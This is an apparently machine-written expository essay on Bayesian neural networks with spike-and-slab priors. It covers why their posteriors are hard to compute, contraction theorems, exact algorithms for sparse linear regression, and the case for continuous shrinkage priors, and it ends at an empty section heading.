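# Why spike-and-slab posteriors are hard to compute for neural networks, and the case for continuous sparsity-inducing priors

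## Bayesian neural networks and the spike-and-slab prior

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and the constants, and a count of the weights usually includes the constants. A small network for predicting house prices has several hundred weights, while a large language model has billions.

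Ordinary training looks for the one setting of the weights that best fits the n training examples, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over all possible settings, which is updated with data. The aim is to know when to trust a prediction. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial for practitioners, mentions autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as areas where an overconfident network can do serious damage before anyone notices.

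The distribution before anyone has looked at the data is the prior, p(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. Jospin and colleagues recommend it as a default but concede that no theoretical argument makes it better than the alternatives. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the training data D if θ were the true weights. For numerical outputs with Gaussian noise, it falls off exponentially as the sum of squared errors grows. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the data:

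$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Ordinary training looks for the θ that maximises the numerator of Bayes' rule, which means fitting the data with a penalty that comes from the prior. A Gaussian prior corresponds to a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

To predict the output y for a new input x, one works out the prediction under every setting of the weights and averages in proportion to posterior probability:

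$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta^{s})$$

The sum on the right uses S settings drawn at random from the posterior. The more the drawn networks' predictions for x differ, the more uncertainty remains after seeing the data.

### Why the posterior needs approximating

The denominator in Bayes' theorem, called the evidence, is the integral of the numerator over all the weights, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the exponent of the numerator is quadratic in the weights, and the integral has a known formula. In a neural network, the first layer's weights sit inside a tanh, whose output is multiplied by the next layer's weights and passed through another tanh, and so on. The exponent is then no longer quadratic, and the integral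 has no known formula.

Evaluating the posterior on a grid is also infeasible, even for a tiny network. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) tests a new sampling method on, among others, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and 752 weights. A grid with ten values per weight would need 10^752 evaluations for this network. The posterior also has a huge number of peaks, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the function unchanged. The number of these equivalent settings grows factorially with the number of units (Jospin and colleagues), and for a layer of 50 units it is 50!, or about 3 × 10^64.

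Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the evidence. It is a random walk through settings of the weights. In the simplest version, each step proposes a small random move from θ to θ′ and computes the ratio of the numerator at θ′ to the numerator at θ. This equals the ratio of the posterior densities, because the evidence is the same at both points and cancels. If the ratio is above one, the walk moves; otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio. After enough steps, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and its positions serve as draws. Such a sampler is asymptotically exact. However, the mixing time, the number of steps before the walk's distribution is close to the posterior, can be enormous when the peaks lie far apart. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the standard method for small Bayesian neural networks, follows the gradient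 of the log posterior so that it can take long steps and still land in probable places. It therefore needs a density that has a gradient.

Variational inference is faster than exact inference but only approximates the posterior. It uses an optimiser to find the distribution closest to the posterior within a family that is easy to handle. The most common choice is the mean-field family, in which all weights are independent and each has its own mean and variance. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) over the approximating distribution q. The unknown evidence only adds a constant to this divergence, which the optimiser can ignore, so the method needs not much more computation than ordinary training. However, if the posterior lies outside the family, running the optimiser for longer does not remove the error. For example, a mean-field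 distribution cannot represent the dependence between two weights when a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

### The prior with exact zeros

Under a Gaussian prior, every weight is nonzero with probability one. Under a spike-and-slab prior, each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − w, and otherwise comes from a spread-out density g:

$$p(\theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\left[(1-w)\,\delta_0(\theta_j) + w\,g(\theta_j)\right]$$

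Here the spike δ₀ is a point mass, which puts all its probability on zero, and g is the slab. To draw a network from this prior, we toss a biased coin for each weight to decide whether it is nonzero, then draw the nonzero values from g. The nonzero weights form the support. With d weights there are 2^d possible supports, and the expected number of nonzero weights is k = wd, where w is the prior inclusion probability of each weight. A weight's posterior inclusion probability is the probability that it is nonzero given the data.

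The spike-and-slab prior comes from regression, where the weights are coefficients and the goal is to choose which of many candidate inputs to keep. Ishwaran and Rao (2005), in *Spike and slab variable selection*, name Lempers (1971) and Mitchell and Beauchamp (1988) among its pioneers. The phrase "spike and slab" originally described a point mass at zero together with a flat, uniform distribution. George and McCulloch (1993) introduced MCMC to search through the possible subsets of inputs and replaced the point mass with a very narrow Gaussian, so no coefficient in their model is ever exactly zero.

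George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, later compared the two versions. A narrow Gaussian suits an analyst who wants to drop effects too small to matter in practice, whereas under a point mass any nonzero effect, however small, will enter the model once there are enough data. Their original sampler, which updated the coefficients and the zero-or-not indicators in turn, gets stuck with a point mass because a coefficient at zero forces its indicator to "zero", and that indicator then holds the coefficient at zero. Banerjee, Castillo and Ghosal (2021), in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models*, call the point-mass version "hard" and the narrow-Gaussian version "soft". Statisticians treat the hard version as an ideal, and "spike-and-slab" without a qualifier means that version from here on.

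Zero weights are useful for more than choosing inputs. Setting most of a network's weights to zero compresses it, so it needs less memory and less arithmetic. On the house-price data, with w = 0.1, Arnstad and colleagues' small networks had about 85% of their weights at exactly zero. Their typical prediction error was 3.07 (thousand dollars), compared with 2.86 for a dense Bayesian network, a difference smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Zeros also help with interpretation. In Arnstad and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, the inclusion probabilities of the input weights are low for pixels that carry no information.

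The argument that sparsity improves calibration, the match between stated and actual uncertainty, is subtler. Suppose a pixel is black in every training image. The data then provide no information about the weights attached to it, so under a Gaussian prior those weights keep their full prior spread in the posterior. When a test image has noise at that pixel, these random weights carry the noise into the prediction. In Arnstad and colleagues' digit experiment, only 5% of such weights were nonzero under the spike-and-slab prior, compared with all of them under the dense prior, and the sparse network withstood added noise better. It still did worse than an ordinarily trained network, and the researchers did not expect these runs to have converged. On the house-price data, where the test examples resemble the training examples, the small dense networks' 90% intervals already covered about 90%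 of outcomes, so there was little room for sparsity to improve calibration.

### One weight

The smallest possible model has one weight θ and one observation, y = θ + noise. Let the noise variance be 1, the slab a standard Gaussian N(0, 1), and w = 0.1. If θ is zero, y has distribution N(0, 1). If θ comes from the slab, y is the sum of two independent standard Gaussians and has distribution N(0, 2). The ratio of the second density to the first is

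$$\frac{e^{y^2/4}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and multiplying it by the prior odds, 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, gives the posterior odds that the weight is nonzero. At y = 2 the ratio is 1.92 and the odds are 0.21, so the inclusion probability is about 0.18. At y = 4 the ratio is 38.6, the odds are 4.3, and the probability is about 0.81. The balance tips at y ≈ 3.2. An observation of 2 would just pass the conventional 5% significance test, yet here it only moves the inclusion probability from 0.10 to 0.18, because the prior holds nine weights in ten to be zero.

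The full posterior at y = 4 is a mixture, with probability 0.19 on exactly zero and 0.81 on a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/2, so no single Gaussian can match it.

The inclusion probability depends on the slab's width, so no slab is simply "uninformative". *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Malsiner-Walli and Wagner, 2018) gives the general formula for uncorrelated inputs, in which one term grows with the strength of the signal and a penalty grows with the slab's variance. In the example, raising that variance from 1 to 100 lowers the inclusion probability at y = 2 from 0.18 to 0.07. At y = 4, the same change raises it to 0.97, because a standard Gaussian slab makes so large a value rather unlikely. A variance of a million lowers it again, to 0.25, because a slab that wide puts very little probability near 4.

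### Two correlated inputs

Now take a regression with two inputs and a weight for each. Scale the inputs so that the squared values of each sum to one, and keep the noise, slab and w as before. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*, write out the posterior probability of each support S for a Gaussian slab. With unit noise it is proportional to

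$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{|S|}\frac{\exp\left(\tfrac12\, b_S^\top A_S^{-1} b_S\right)}{\sqrt{\det A_S}},\qquad A_S = X_S^\top X_S + I,\quad b_S = X_S^\top y$$

where X_S holds the inputs in the support and |S| is their number. The first factor is the prior odds for the extra weights, and the rest measures how well those inputs account for the data.

Suppose each input's inner product with the outputs is 4, so that each input on its own is the one-weight example at y = 4. The table compares uncorrelated inputs with inputs whose correlation is 0.9.

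| Support | Uncorrelated | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weight | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Inclusion probability of each weight | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The entries in the left-hand column are products of the one-weight results, for example 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, give the conditions under which this holds, chiefly uncorrelated inputs and known noise variance. Under these conditions, d weights need only d small calculations.

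The shortcut fails in the right-hand column because the two inputs carry nearly the same information. Once one is in the model, adding the other improves the fit only modestly, and the prior factor of 1/9 outweighs the gain. Multiplying the separate inclusion probabilities would give 0.28 for "both" and 0.22 for "neither", but the true values are 0.15 and 0.09. Getting the true values requires computing all four supports and comparing them.

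Looking at each weight's inclusion probability separately can also mislead. If the two inner products are 3.5 instead of 4, each weight's inclusion probability is 0.45, but the probability that at least one of them is nonzero is 0.79. Barbieri and Berger proposed keeping exactly the variables whose inclusion probability is at least one half, and proved this rule optimal for prediction in several settings, including uncorrelated inputs. Here it would drop both inputs. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) studies the extreme case of exact duplicates, with a slab that accounts for the correlation, and shows that the best model for prediction depends on the probability that at least one copy belongs in the model.

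The choice of slab also makes a large difference here. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner simulated 100 data sets with nine correlated inputs, some of which had no effect. One input with no effect had an inclusion probability above one half in 58 of the data sets under an independent slab, but in only 6 under a slab shaped to match the correlations.

Correlation of this kind is normal in a neural network. Units in one layer all receive the same inputs, and when two of them compute similar things, the next layer's weights on their outputs are in the same position as the two weights above. The four supports of two weights are easy to compare, but the number of supports doubles with each added weight. George and McCulloch (1997) put the limit for listing all subsets in regression at about 25 variables, or 33 million subsets. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper, *Algorithms for Bayesian variable selection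 in regression*, used a branch-and-bound method on a Cray supercomputer to skip subsets that were certain to have negligible probability. The 752-weight network has about 10^226 supports, and the formula above no longer applies, because in a nonlinear network the probability of even one support is an integral without a closed form.

### The argument for continuous priors

This difficulty has led many statisticians and machine-learning researchers to give up exact zeros. Their argument has four premises:

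1. The spike-and-slab posterior is the statistical ideal. Kumar and colleagues cite a string of papers that call it the "theoretical ideal" or "gold standard", and the second phrase is still current in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), on using language models to help choose inputs.
2. Nobody can compute it for large models. According to the review *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020), exploring the full posterior in high dimensions can be "computationally prohibitive", largely because of the discrete indicators.
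3. Continuous priors can be computed with. These have an ordinary density, sharply peaked at zero and with heavy tails, so that HMC and gradient-based optimisers apply. The horseshoe is the best-known example.
4. Continuous priors keep most of what was valuable in the ideal.

Each premise needs qualification. Praise for the spike-and-slab posterior comes mainly from work on regression, and the examples show that its answers depend heavily on the slab. The claim that it cannot be computed might mean that no algorithm can succeed on the worst problems, or only that the usual samplers are slow on typical ones. Kumar and colleagues have a sampler for linear regression that provably runs in polynomial time when the inputs are close to uncorrelated and n exceeds roughly k³. Arnstad and colleagues sample networks of several thousand weights, with some weights exactly zero, though slowly. Continuous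 priors provide a gradient, which removes the 2^d supports, but every peak still has 50! copies.

The last premise is the hardest to check, because it compares continuous priors with the spike-and-slab posterior, which nobody can compute for these models if the second premise is right. The evidence has to come from theorems about the ideal posterior, models small enough to solve exactly, or predictions on new data, and a prior can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

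## What is proved about the ideal spike-and-slab posterior

The evidence that the spike-and-slab posterior is a statistical ideal consists mostly of theorems about large data sets. These theorems assume that a fixed function f₀ produced the outputs, apart from noise, and establish how quickly the posterior concentrates around f₀ as the sample size n grows. The function f₀ need not come from the prior or even be a neural network.

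### Contraction and the minimax rate

In the standard setting, each output is yᵢ = f₀(xᵢ) plus standard Gaussian noise, where xᵢ is a list of p inputs between 0 and 1. The distance ‖f − f₀‖ₙ between a network's function f and the truth is the root mean square of f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ) over the n training inputs. The posterior contracts at rate εₙ if

$$\Pi\big(f:\ \|f-f_0\|_n > M_n\,\varepsilon_n \mid D\big)\to 0$$

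for all but increasingly rare data sets, and for every sequence Mₙ that goes to infinity, however slowly. Nearly all the posterior probability then lies in a ball around f₀ with a radius only slightly larger than εₙ. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, note that such a result bounds two things at once: the typical error of a point estimate such as the posterior mean, and the typical spread of the posterior around the truth.

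For a single unknown number with a Gaussian prior, the posterior after n observations has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and its centre is off by about as much. The rate is n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves the error. A whole function is harder to learn, and how much harder depends on its smoothness α. If α = 1, the function's value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. If α = 2, the same holds for its slope, and so on, with fractional values in between. Over all such functions (the Hölder class) the minimax rate is

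$$n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+p)}$$

No estimator, Bayesian or otherwise, can guarantee a faster rate for the whole class. No posterior can guarantee faster contraction either, because the centre of the smallest ball containing most of its probability would then be an estimator that beats the minimax rate.

The number of inputs p is in the denominator of the exponent, and its effect is large. The table uses α = 2 and sets all constants to one.

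| Inputs p | Exponent | Data needed for an error of 0.1 | Factor of extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 316 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 10⁷ | 128 |
| 50 | 0.037 | 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 0.019 | 10⁵² | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, for which the same formula requires 10³⁹⁴ training images. Networks learn to classify such images from tens of thousands of examples, so the functions they learn must have much more structure than smoothness. In these theorems, "optimal" means optimal for the worst function in the class.

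### Polson and Ročková's theorem

Polson and Ročková proved that a spike-and-slab posterior over deep networks contracts at nearly the minimax rate. Their networks have L hidden layers, each with 12pN ReLU units, where N sets the width. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs (less a constant) if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Their prior fixes the number k of nonzero weights, gives equal probability to every support of that size, and draws each nonzero weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The coin-tossing prior of the previous section also gives equal probability to all supports of the same size, so the two priors differ in how k is chosen and in the slab.

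The choice of L, N and k comes from an approximation theorem by Schmidt-Hieber, which guarantees that some sparse ReLU network lies close to any given smooth function. For a known α, Polson and Ročková take:

- depth L = 8 + (⌊log₂ n⌋ + 5)(1 + ⌈log₂ p⌉), which grows like log n;
- a width multiplier N proportional to n^(p/(2α+p)) / log n;
- at most 94p²(α+1)^(2p) · N · (L + ⌈log₂ p⌉) nonzero weights, which grows like n^(p/(2α+p)).

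By the theorem, if f₀ is bounded and has smoothness α < p, and p stays fixed as n grows, the posterior contracts at the rate n^(−α/(2α+p)) (log n)^δ for δ > 1. This is the minimax rate apart from the logarithmic factor. Regression trees and forests are near-minimax only up to α = 1, because they are built from step functions.

With two inputs, α = 1, a million data points, and the unspecified constant in N set to one, N is 72, and the network has 56 hidden layers of 1,728 units and about 164 million weights. The bound on the number of nonzero weights is about 25 million, or 25 for every data point. The minimax rate is 0.03, but even with δ = 1 the logarithm multiplies it by 14, to 0.44. The guarantee is therefore nearly uninformative for a function with values between −1 and 1. With ten inputs and α = 2, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires N to be at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which takes about 300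 million data points.

In practice the smoothness α is unknown, so Polson and Ročková also put priors on the network's size: a Poisson distribution (without zero) for N, and a distribution proportional to e^(−λk) for k, with λ a positive constant. The depth formula does not involve α, so it is unchanged. They prove that the posterior contracts at the same rate as before, even though the prior no longer depends on α. This property, called adaptation, is the best argument for a full posterior here. Schmidt-Hieber's estimator, a least-squares fit over sparse networks, also reaches the near-minimax rate, but its sparsity has to match the unknown smoothness.

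A corollary states that the posterior probability of networks wider or denser than the optimal order goes to zero. Polson and Ročková describe this as a proof that the networks do not overfit. The result puts an upper limit on network size but does not guarantee that the posterior finds the right connections.

### Why sparsity enters the proof

The proof follows a general method by Ghosal and van der Vaart. With unit Gaussian noise, the likelihood of f₀ typically exceeds that of a function at distance ε by a factor of about e^(nε²/2). This factor can be too small for two reasons. If the class of networks contains far more than e^(nε²) clearly different functions, a wrong one will probably fit the noise well by chance. And if the prior probability of functions close to f₀ is far below e^(−nε²), the likelihood factor cannot compensate.

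A network with k nonzero weights out of d has at most d^k possible supports. Recording each nonzero weight to a precision τ allows about 1/τ values, so there are roughly (d/τ)^k distinguishable networks. The prior probability near any one of them is at least about (τ/d)^k, since a draw from the prior must have the right support and k values within τ of the right ones. The log of the number of networks and the negative log of the prior probability are therefore both at most about k log(d/τ), and the proof works if this is at most a constant times nε².

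At the minimax rate, nε² equals n^(p/(2α+p)). Apart from logarithmic factors, this is also the number of nonzero weights used in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem to approximate f₀ to within ε. A sparse network therefore has just enough weights to approximate the function, and few enough to estimate from the data. In the example with two inputs, nε² is 1,000. A fully connected network of the same shape has on the order of N² weights, here 1,000² = 1,000,000, so the argument would yield a much slower rate.

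The extra logarithmic factors come mostly from depth. A small error in an early layer can grow in every later layer, so τ must shrink roughly like n^(−L). With L proportional to log n, log(1/τ) grows like (log n)².

This explains why sparsity is sufficient, but it does not show that sparsity is necessary, because a dense network can have a different shape. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier theorems in which dense networks with ordinary continuous priors reach the same kind of rate. So the spike-and-slab posterior is not the only one that is near-optimal by this standard.

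### Finding the right connections

A posterior can concentrate near the true function and still leave it uncertain which weights are nonzero. Using inclusion probabilities to find out which inputs matter therefore requires a stronger theorem. Sun, Song and Liang (2021) prove one under several conditions in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*.

Their prior is the soft version, with Gaussians for both spike and slab, but the theorem requires an extremely narrow spike. For a network with 10,000 weights in three layers, 1,000 data points and a slab with standard deviation 1, the spike's standard deviation can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, up to a constant, so the spike is effectively a point mass.

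Since f₀ is usually not a network, Sun and colleagues define the true network as the sparsest one that approximates f₀ to within a tolerance that shrinks as n grows. They also map every network to one standard representative of its equivalent networks, which removes the copies that arise from swapping hidden units. Under their conditions, the posterior inclusion probability of every connection converges to one if the connection is in the true network and to zero otherwise. Keeping the connections with a probability above one half, which is Barbieri and Berger's rule from regression, recovers the true network with probability tending to one. The number of inputs can grow almost exponentially with n, whereas Polson and Ročková have to hold it fixed.

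The key condition is identifiability, which requires networks that predict almost the same as the true one to have the same structure as well. Taken literally, this fails whenever there is room for a spare hidden unit, because splitting one unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the function unchanged but adds connections. The formal condition averages over the posterior, so it can still hold if such redundant networks have vanishing posterior probability. Sun and colleagues assume this rather than prove it. They also do not establish whether the inputs in the true network are the ones on which f₀ depends, although the two sets agreed in their simulated example.

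The theorem also requires an oddly small prior inclusion probability w. It must be smaller than 1/d by a factor that goes to zero as n grows, so the prior expected number of nonzero weights in the entire network, k = wd, is less than one. Arnstad and colleagues used w = 0.1.

### Whether the uncertainty has the right width

Contraction rates are stated only up to constants, but the width of error bars depends on those constants. A posterior centred on a good estimate but half as wide as that estimate's sampling variation contracts at the right rate, yet its 95% intervals contain the truth only about 67% of the time. For anyone who relies on the error bars, this undercoverage matters more than a logarithmic factor in the rate.

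Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, close the gap for two summaries of the function. For the first, the function's average over the training inputs, they prove that the posterior approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, centred on an efficient estimator, so its 95% intervals contain the true average 95% of the time in the limit. Their formula for the centre simplifies to the plain average of the outputs yᵢ. It is reassuring that the sparse deep network's 25 million weights do no harm here, but in the limit they give the same interval that a user could compute from the textbook standard error of a mean.

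The second summary is the average of the squared function, which is useful for testing whether there is any signal. This result needs α > p/2, because the squared error εₙ² has to shrink faster than 1/√n. With ten inputs, the function's smoothness α must be greater than 5. Both results also hold when α is unknown.

To prove these theorems, Wang and Ročková changed the prior. They removed the spike from the top layer and gave its weights a Gaussian prior, so that changing the final constant can always shift the whole function slightly. The proof for the plain average requires only this shift. For a weighted average, such as one over a particular group of patients, the top layer would also have to approximate the weighting function closely, and they could not prove this in general. They leave uncertainty about the entire function to future work, so their theorems do not cover an interval for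 the prediction at one new input.

### Functions with more structure

The table of data requirements suggests that a theory for realistic problems needs smaller classes of functions. Lee and colleagues provide such a theory for Besov spaces, which include functions with jumps and kinks. They allow a different smoothness sⱼ for each input j and combine them into one number, the intrinsic smoothness:

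$$\tilde s = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{1}{s_j}\Big)^{-1}$$

They prove that the spike-and-slab posterior contracts at the rate n^(−s̃/(2s̃+1)) (log n)^(3/2). If all the inputs have the same smoothness α, then s̃ = α/p and the rate is the same as before. If one of ten inputs has smoothness 1 and the other nine have smoothness 9, then s̃ = 1/2 and the rate is n^(−1/4), the same as for a function of two inputs with smoothness 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 then takes 10⁴ data points, compared with 10¹² if all ten inputs are treated as having smoothness 1.

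A second theorem covers functions built by composing simpler ones. If f₀ is a sum of one-input functions, the exponent is the same as for a one-input problem, whatever the value of p. The slab can be Gaussian as well as uniform, the noise variance can be unknown, and priors on width and sparsity again remove the need to know the smoothness. Lee and colleagues also measure the error on new inputs from the same distribution, whereas Polson and Ročková measure it at the training inputs. The constants are no better than before, and the depth still grows with log n, but this result supports the premise much better than the original theorem does, because it covers the kind of function for which deep networks might have an advantage.

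The newest extension is to networks that solve differential equations. *Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs* (Zhao and Lu, 2026) studies equations such as the one for the steady temperature in a solid body with heat sources inside. The data are n noisy measurements of the heat source at random points inside the body and n noisy measurements of the temperature, taken only on its surface. A physics-informed network represents the temperature, and its likelihood depends on how well it satisfies the equation and matches the surface values at the measured points.

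For a solution with smoothness α > 2 in p dimensions, the posterior contracts at

$$n^{-\frac{\alpha-2}{p+2(\alpha-2)}}\,(\log n)^{1/2}$$

Two orders of smoothness disappear because the heat source depends on second derivatives of the temperature. In three dimensions with α = 4, the exponent is 2/7, compared with 4/11 for direct measurements of a function that smooth. Zhao and Lu also prove a lower bound, so no other method can do much better with such data.

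Their spike-and-slab prior has a Poisson width, an inclusion probability that falls as a power of the number of weights, and a random bound on the size of the weights. The depth does not grow with n, though the user has to know an upper limit for α. The main weakness is the error measure, which is the mismatch in the equation and in the surface values. For the temperature itself, this controls only about half a derivative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the heat flow, which depends on a full derivative.

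### What the theorems leave out

One objection is that the prior in most of these theorems depends on the sample size n. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026) point out in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* that this is true of Polson and Ročková's construction and its best-known successors. Even in the version that adapts to unknown smoothness, the network's depth depends on n. By the theorem, someone who collects twice as much data should then start again with a different prior, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prior represents beliefs held before seeing the data. Nguyen and colleagues show that the dependence is avoidable in at least one case, since a tempered posterior under a fixed prior on dense networks with one hidden layer contracts at the near-minimax rate.

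The theorems also concern networks that grow with the data, whereas practitioners usually fit a network of fixed size. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, criticise much of the theory for unrealistic assumptions and apply a stricter test to fixed-size networks. They use a network's output as the prior for a list of three or more unknown means, and ask whether the resulting estimate has the smallest possible worst-case error, constants included. With Gaussian weights of fixed scale it does not, because the prior makes large values too improbable and the estimate shrinks them too much. With a further prior on the overall scale, it does when there are at least five means. The result shows that a good rate does not guarantee a good estimate at a given sample size, but the paper does not test spike-and-slab weights.

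The largest omission from the contraction theorems above is computation. They all concern the exact posterior, summed over all supports and integrated over all weights. They also concern functions, so they are unaffected by the equivalent copies of a network that are such an obstacle to a random walk.

Polson and Ročková only suggest ways to compute the posterior. Their main suggestion alternates ordinary training with an update of each weight's inclusion probability. It works for mixtures of Gaussian or Laplace distributions, which they describe as continuous approximations of the prior in their theorems, so even the founding paper's main computational method doesn't keep that prior's exact zeros.

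Sun and colleagues also supply an algorithm, which trains a dense network by gradient descent and estimates the inclusion probabilities from the final weights. Their error bound for these estimates is of order k⁴/n, where k is here the number of connections in the true network. With a million data points, the bound is informative only if the true network has fewer than about 30 connections. The bound also requires nearly all the posterior probability to lie around a single peak, which cannot hold in a network with interchangeable units unless one first discards the equivalent copies.

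Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, also say that this line of theory lacks an efficient implementation. Variational approximations have their own contraction theorems. The theorems about the ideal posterior do not apply to the draws of a sampler that stops too early or never leaves one peak, because those draws come from a different distribution.

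## When the exact posterior can be computed: results from linear regression

Researchers who call the spike-and-slab posterior "intractable" can mean that there are too many supports to list, that the problem is NP-hard and so unlikely to have a fast algorithm for every instance, or that a particular MCMC sampler takes too long to mix. A problem with too many supports to list can still be easy to solve, and one slow sampler doesn't mean that all samplers are slow.

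Linear regression is the best place to tell them apart because its posterior has an explicit formula. The model is y = Xθ + noise, where y holds the n outputs, X is an n × d matrix with one column per input, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ².

### A mixture of 2^d Gaussians

With a standard Gaussian slab, Kumar and colleagues write the whole posterior as

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\sum_{S}\omega(S)\;N\!\left(A_S^{-1}b_S,\;A_S^{-1}\right)$$

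The sum runs over all 2^d supports S, and the coefficients outside S are exactly zero. The weight ω(S) is the posterior probability of S. It comes from the formula behind the earlier table for two correlated inputs, which multiplies the prior odds by a measure of fit that contains an exponential. With noise variance σ², X_SᵀX_S/σ² and X_Sᵀy/σ² replace X_SᵀX_S and X_Sᵀy in that formula. Drawing from the posterior means picking a support with probability ω(S) and then drawing its coefficients from the matching Gaussian. The second step is ordinary linear algebra on a small matrix. The first is hard because the formula gives ω(S) only up to a constant, and the constant is a sum over every support.

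With d = 1,000 inputs there are about 10^301 supports, of which 2.6 × 10^23 have exactly k = 10 nonzero coefficients. Evaluating all of these smaller supports at a billion per second would take about eight million years.

A sum over 2^d subsets can be easy or hard to compute, depending on the structure of its terms. For example, multiplying out (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)···(1 + a_d) gives 2^d terms, one for each subset of the a's, but because their sum factors into this product, computing it takes only d additions and d − 1 multiplications.

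### One observation per coefficient

Researchers can compute the exact posterior in the simplest sparse linear regression model, where the design matrix X is the identity. The number of observations n then equals the number of coefficients d, and each output is one coefficient plus noise. For example, analysts use this model to find genes whose activity differs between sick and healthy people, with one summary measurement per gene.

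If w is known, the posterior splits into d separate one-weight calculations. In practice w is unknown, and a prior on it ties the coefficients together. If many observations are far from zero, w is probably large, so a borderline observation is more likely to be a real effect. *Needles and Straw in a Haystack* (Castillo and van der Vaart, 2012) treats this case. Its prior first draws the number of nonzero coefficients, then a support of that size uniformly at random, then the values from the slab. The posterior is again a ratio of sums over all subsets.

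Let φ(y) be the density of an observation that is pure noise and ψ(y) its density when the coefficient comes from the slab. For each size m, one needs the sum, over all supports of size m, of the product of ψ(yⱼ) inside the support and φ(yⱼ) outside it. This sum is the coefficient of z^m in the polynomial

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(\varphi(y_j)+\psi(y_j)\,z\big)$$

which a computer can multiply out one factor at a time. Leaving out each observation in turn gives the inclusion probabilities. The total work grows like d³, and the answer is exact, so 2^d supports are no obstacle here at all.

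The method had a practical limit, though. According to van Erven and Szabo (2018), in *Fast Exact Bayesian Inference for Sparse Signals in the Normal Sequence Model*, rounding errors ruin it beyond 250 or sometimes 500 observations. Doing the arithmetic with logarithms cures the rounding but leaves the d³ running time. They replaced the polynomial by a recursion. Go through the observations in order and let F_i(m) be the joint density of the first i observations and the event that m of their coefficients are nonzero. Then

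$$F_i(m)=F_{i-1}(m)\,\big[1-r_{i-1}(m)\big]\,\varphi(y_i)+F_{i-1}(m-1)\,r_{i-1}(m-1)\,\psi(y_i)$$

where r_i(m) is the prior probability that the next coefficient is nonzero when m of the first i are. For a uniform prior on w, it is (m + 1)/(i + 2). The recursion works because the prior depends on how many coefficients are nonzero so far and not on which ones. After i observations the computer has to remember i + 1 numbers instead of 2^i. A second pass in the opposite direction gives every inclusion probability, and the total work grows like d².

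On a gene-expression data set, this algorithm took under 15 minutes, while van Erven and Szabo estimate that the older one would take about 20 days. An ordinary laptop handled 25,000 observations within half an hour. If the prior on w has a smooth enough density, a still faster method replaces that prior with a grid of about √d values of w. The coefficients are independent given each value, so the computation grows as d^1.5, and the same laptop handled 100,000 observations.

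Van Erven and Szabo say that approximate algorithms and continuous shrinkage priors such as the horseshoe attracted so much attention in this model partly because exact computation had been limited to 500 observations. That limit came from rounding errors in one algorithm. They also used their exact results to check a standard MCMC sampler and a variational approximation, and found that both were accurate to surprisingly few decimal places.

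Exact computation also lets one compare priors without sampling error. Castillo and van der Vaart prove that the posterior contracts at the minimax rate if the prior probability of m nonzero coefficients falls exponentially in m, though not too fast, and the slab has tails no lighter than a Laplace distribution, whose density falls like e^(−|θ|). A uniform prior on w violates the first condition. A Beta(1, d + 1) prior, under which the expected number of nonzero coefficients is about one, satisfies it, and van Erven and Szabo found that it also gave better estimates than the uniform prior. The second condition excludes the Gaussian slab, which pulls large coefficients too far towards zero, even though this is the slab for which regression has the explicit formula above.

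In regression with correlated inputs, the matrices X_SᵀX_S have nonzero off-diagonal entries, so ω(S) is no longer a product with one factor per coefficient. The calculation then depends on which inputs are in the support so far, not just how many.

### What NP-hardness rules out

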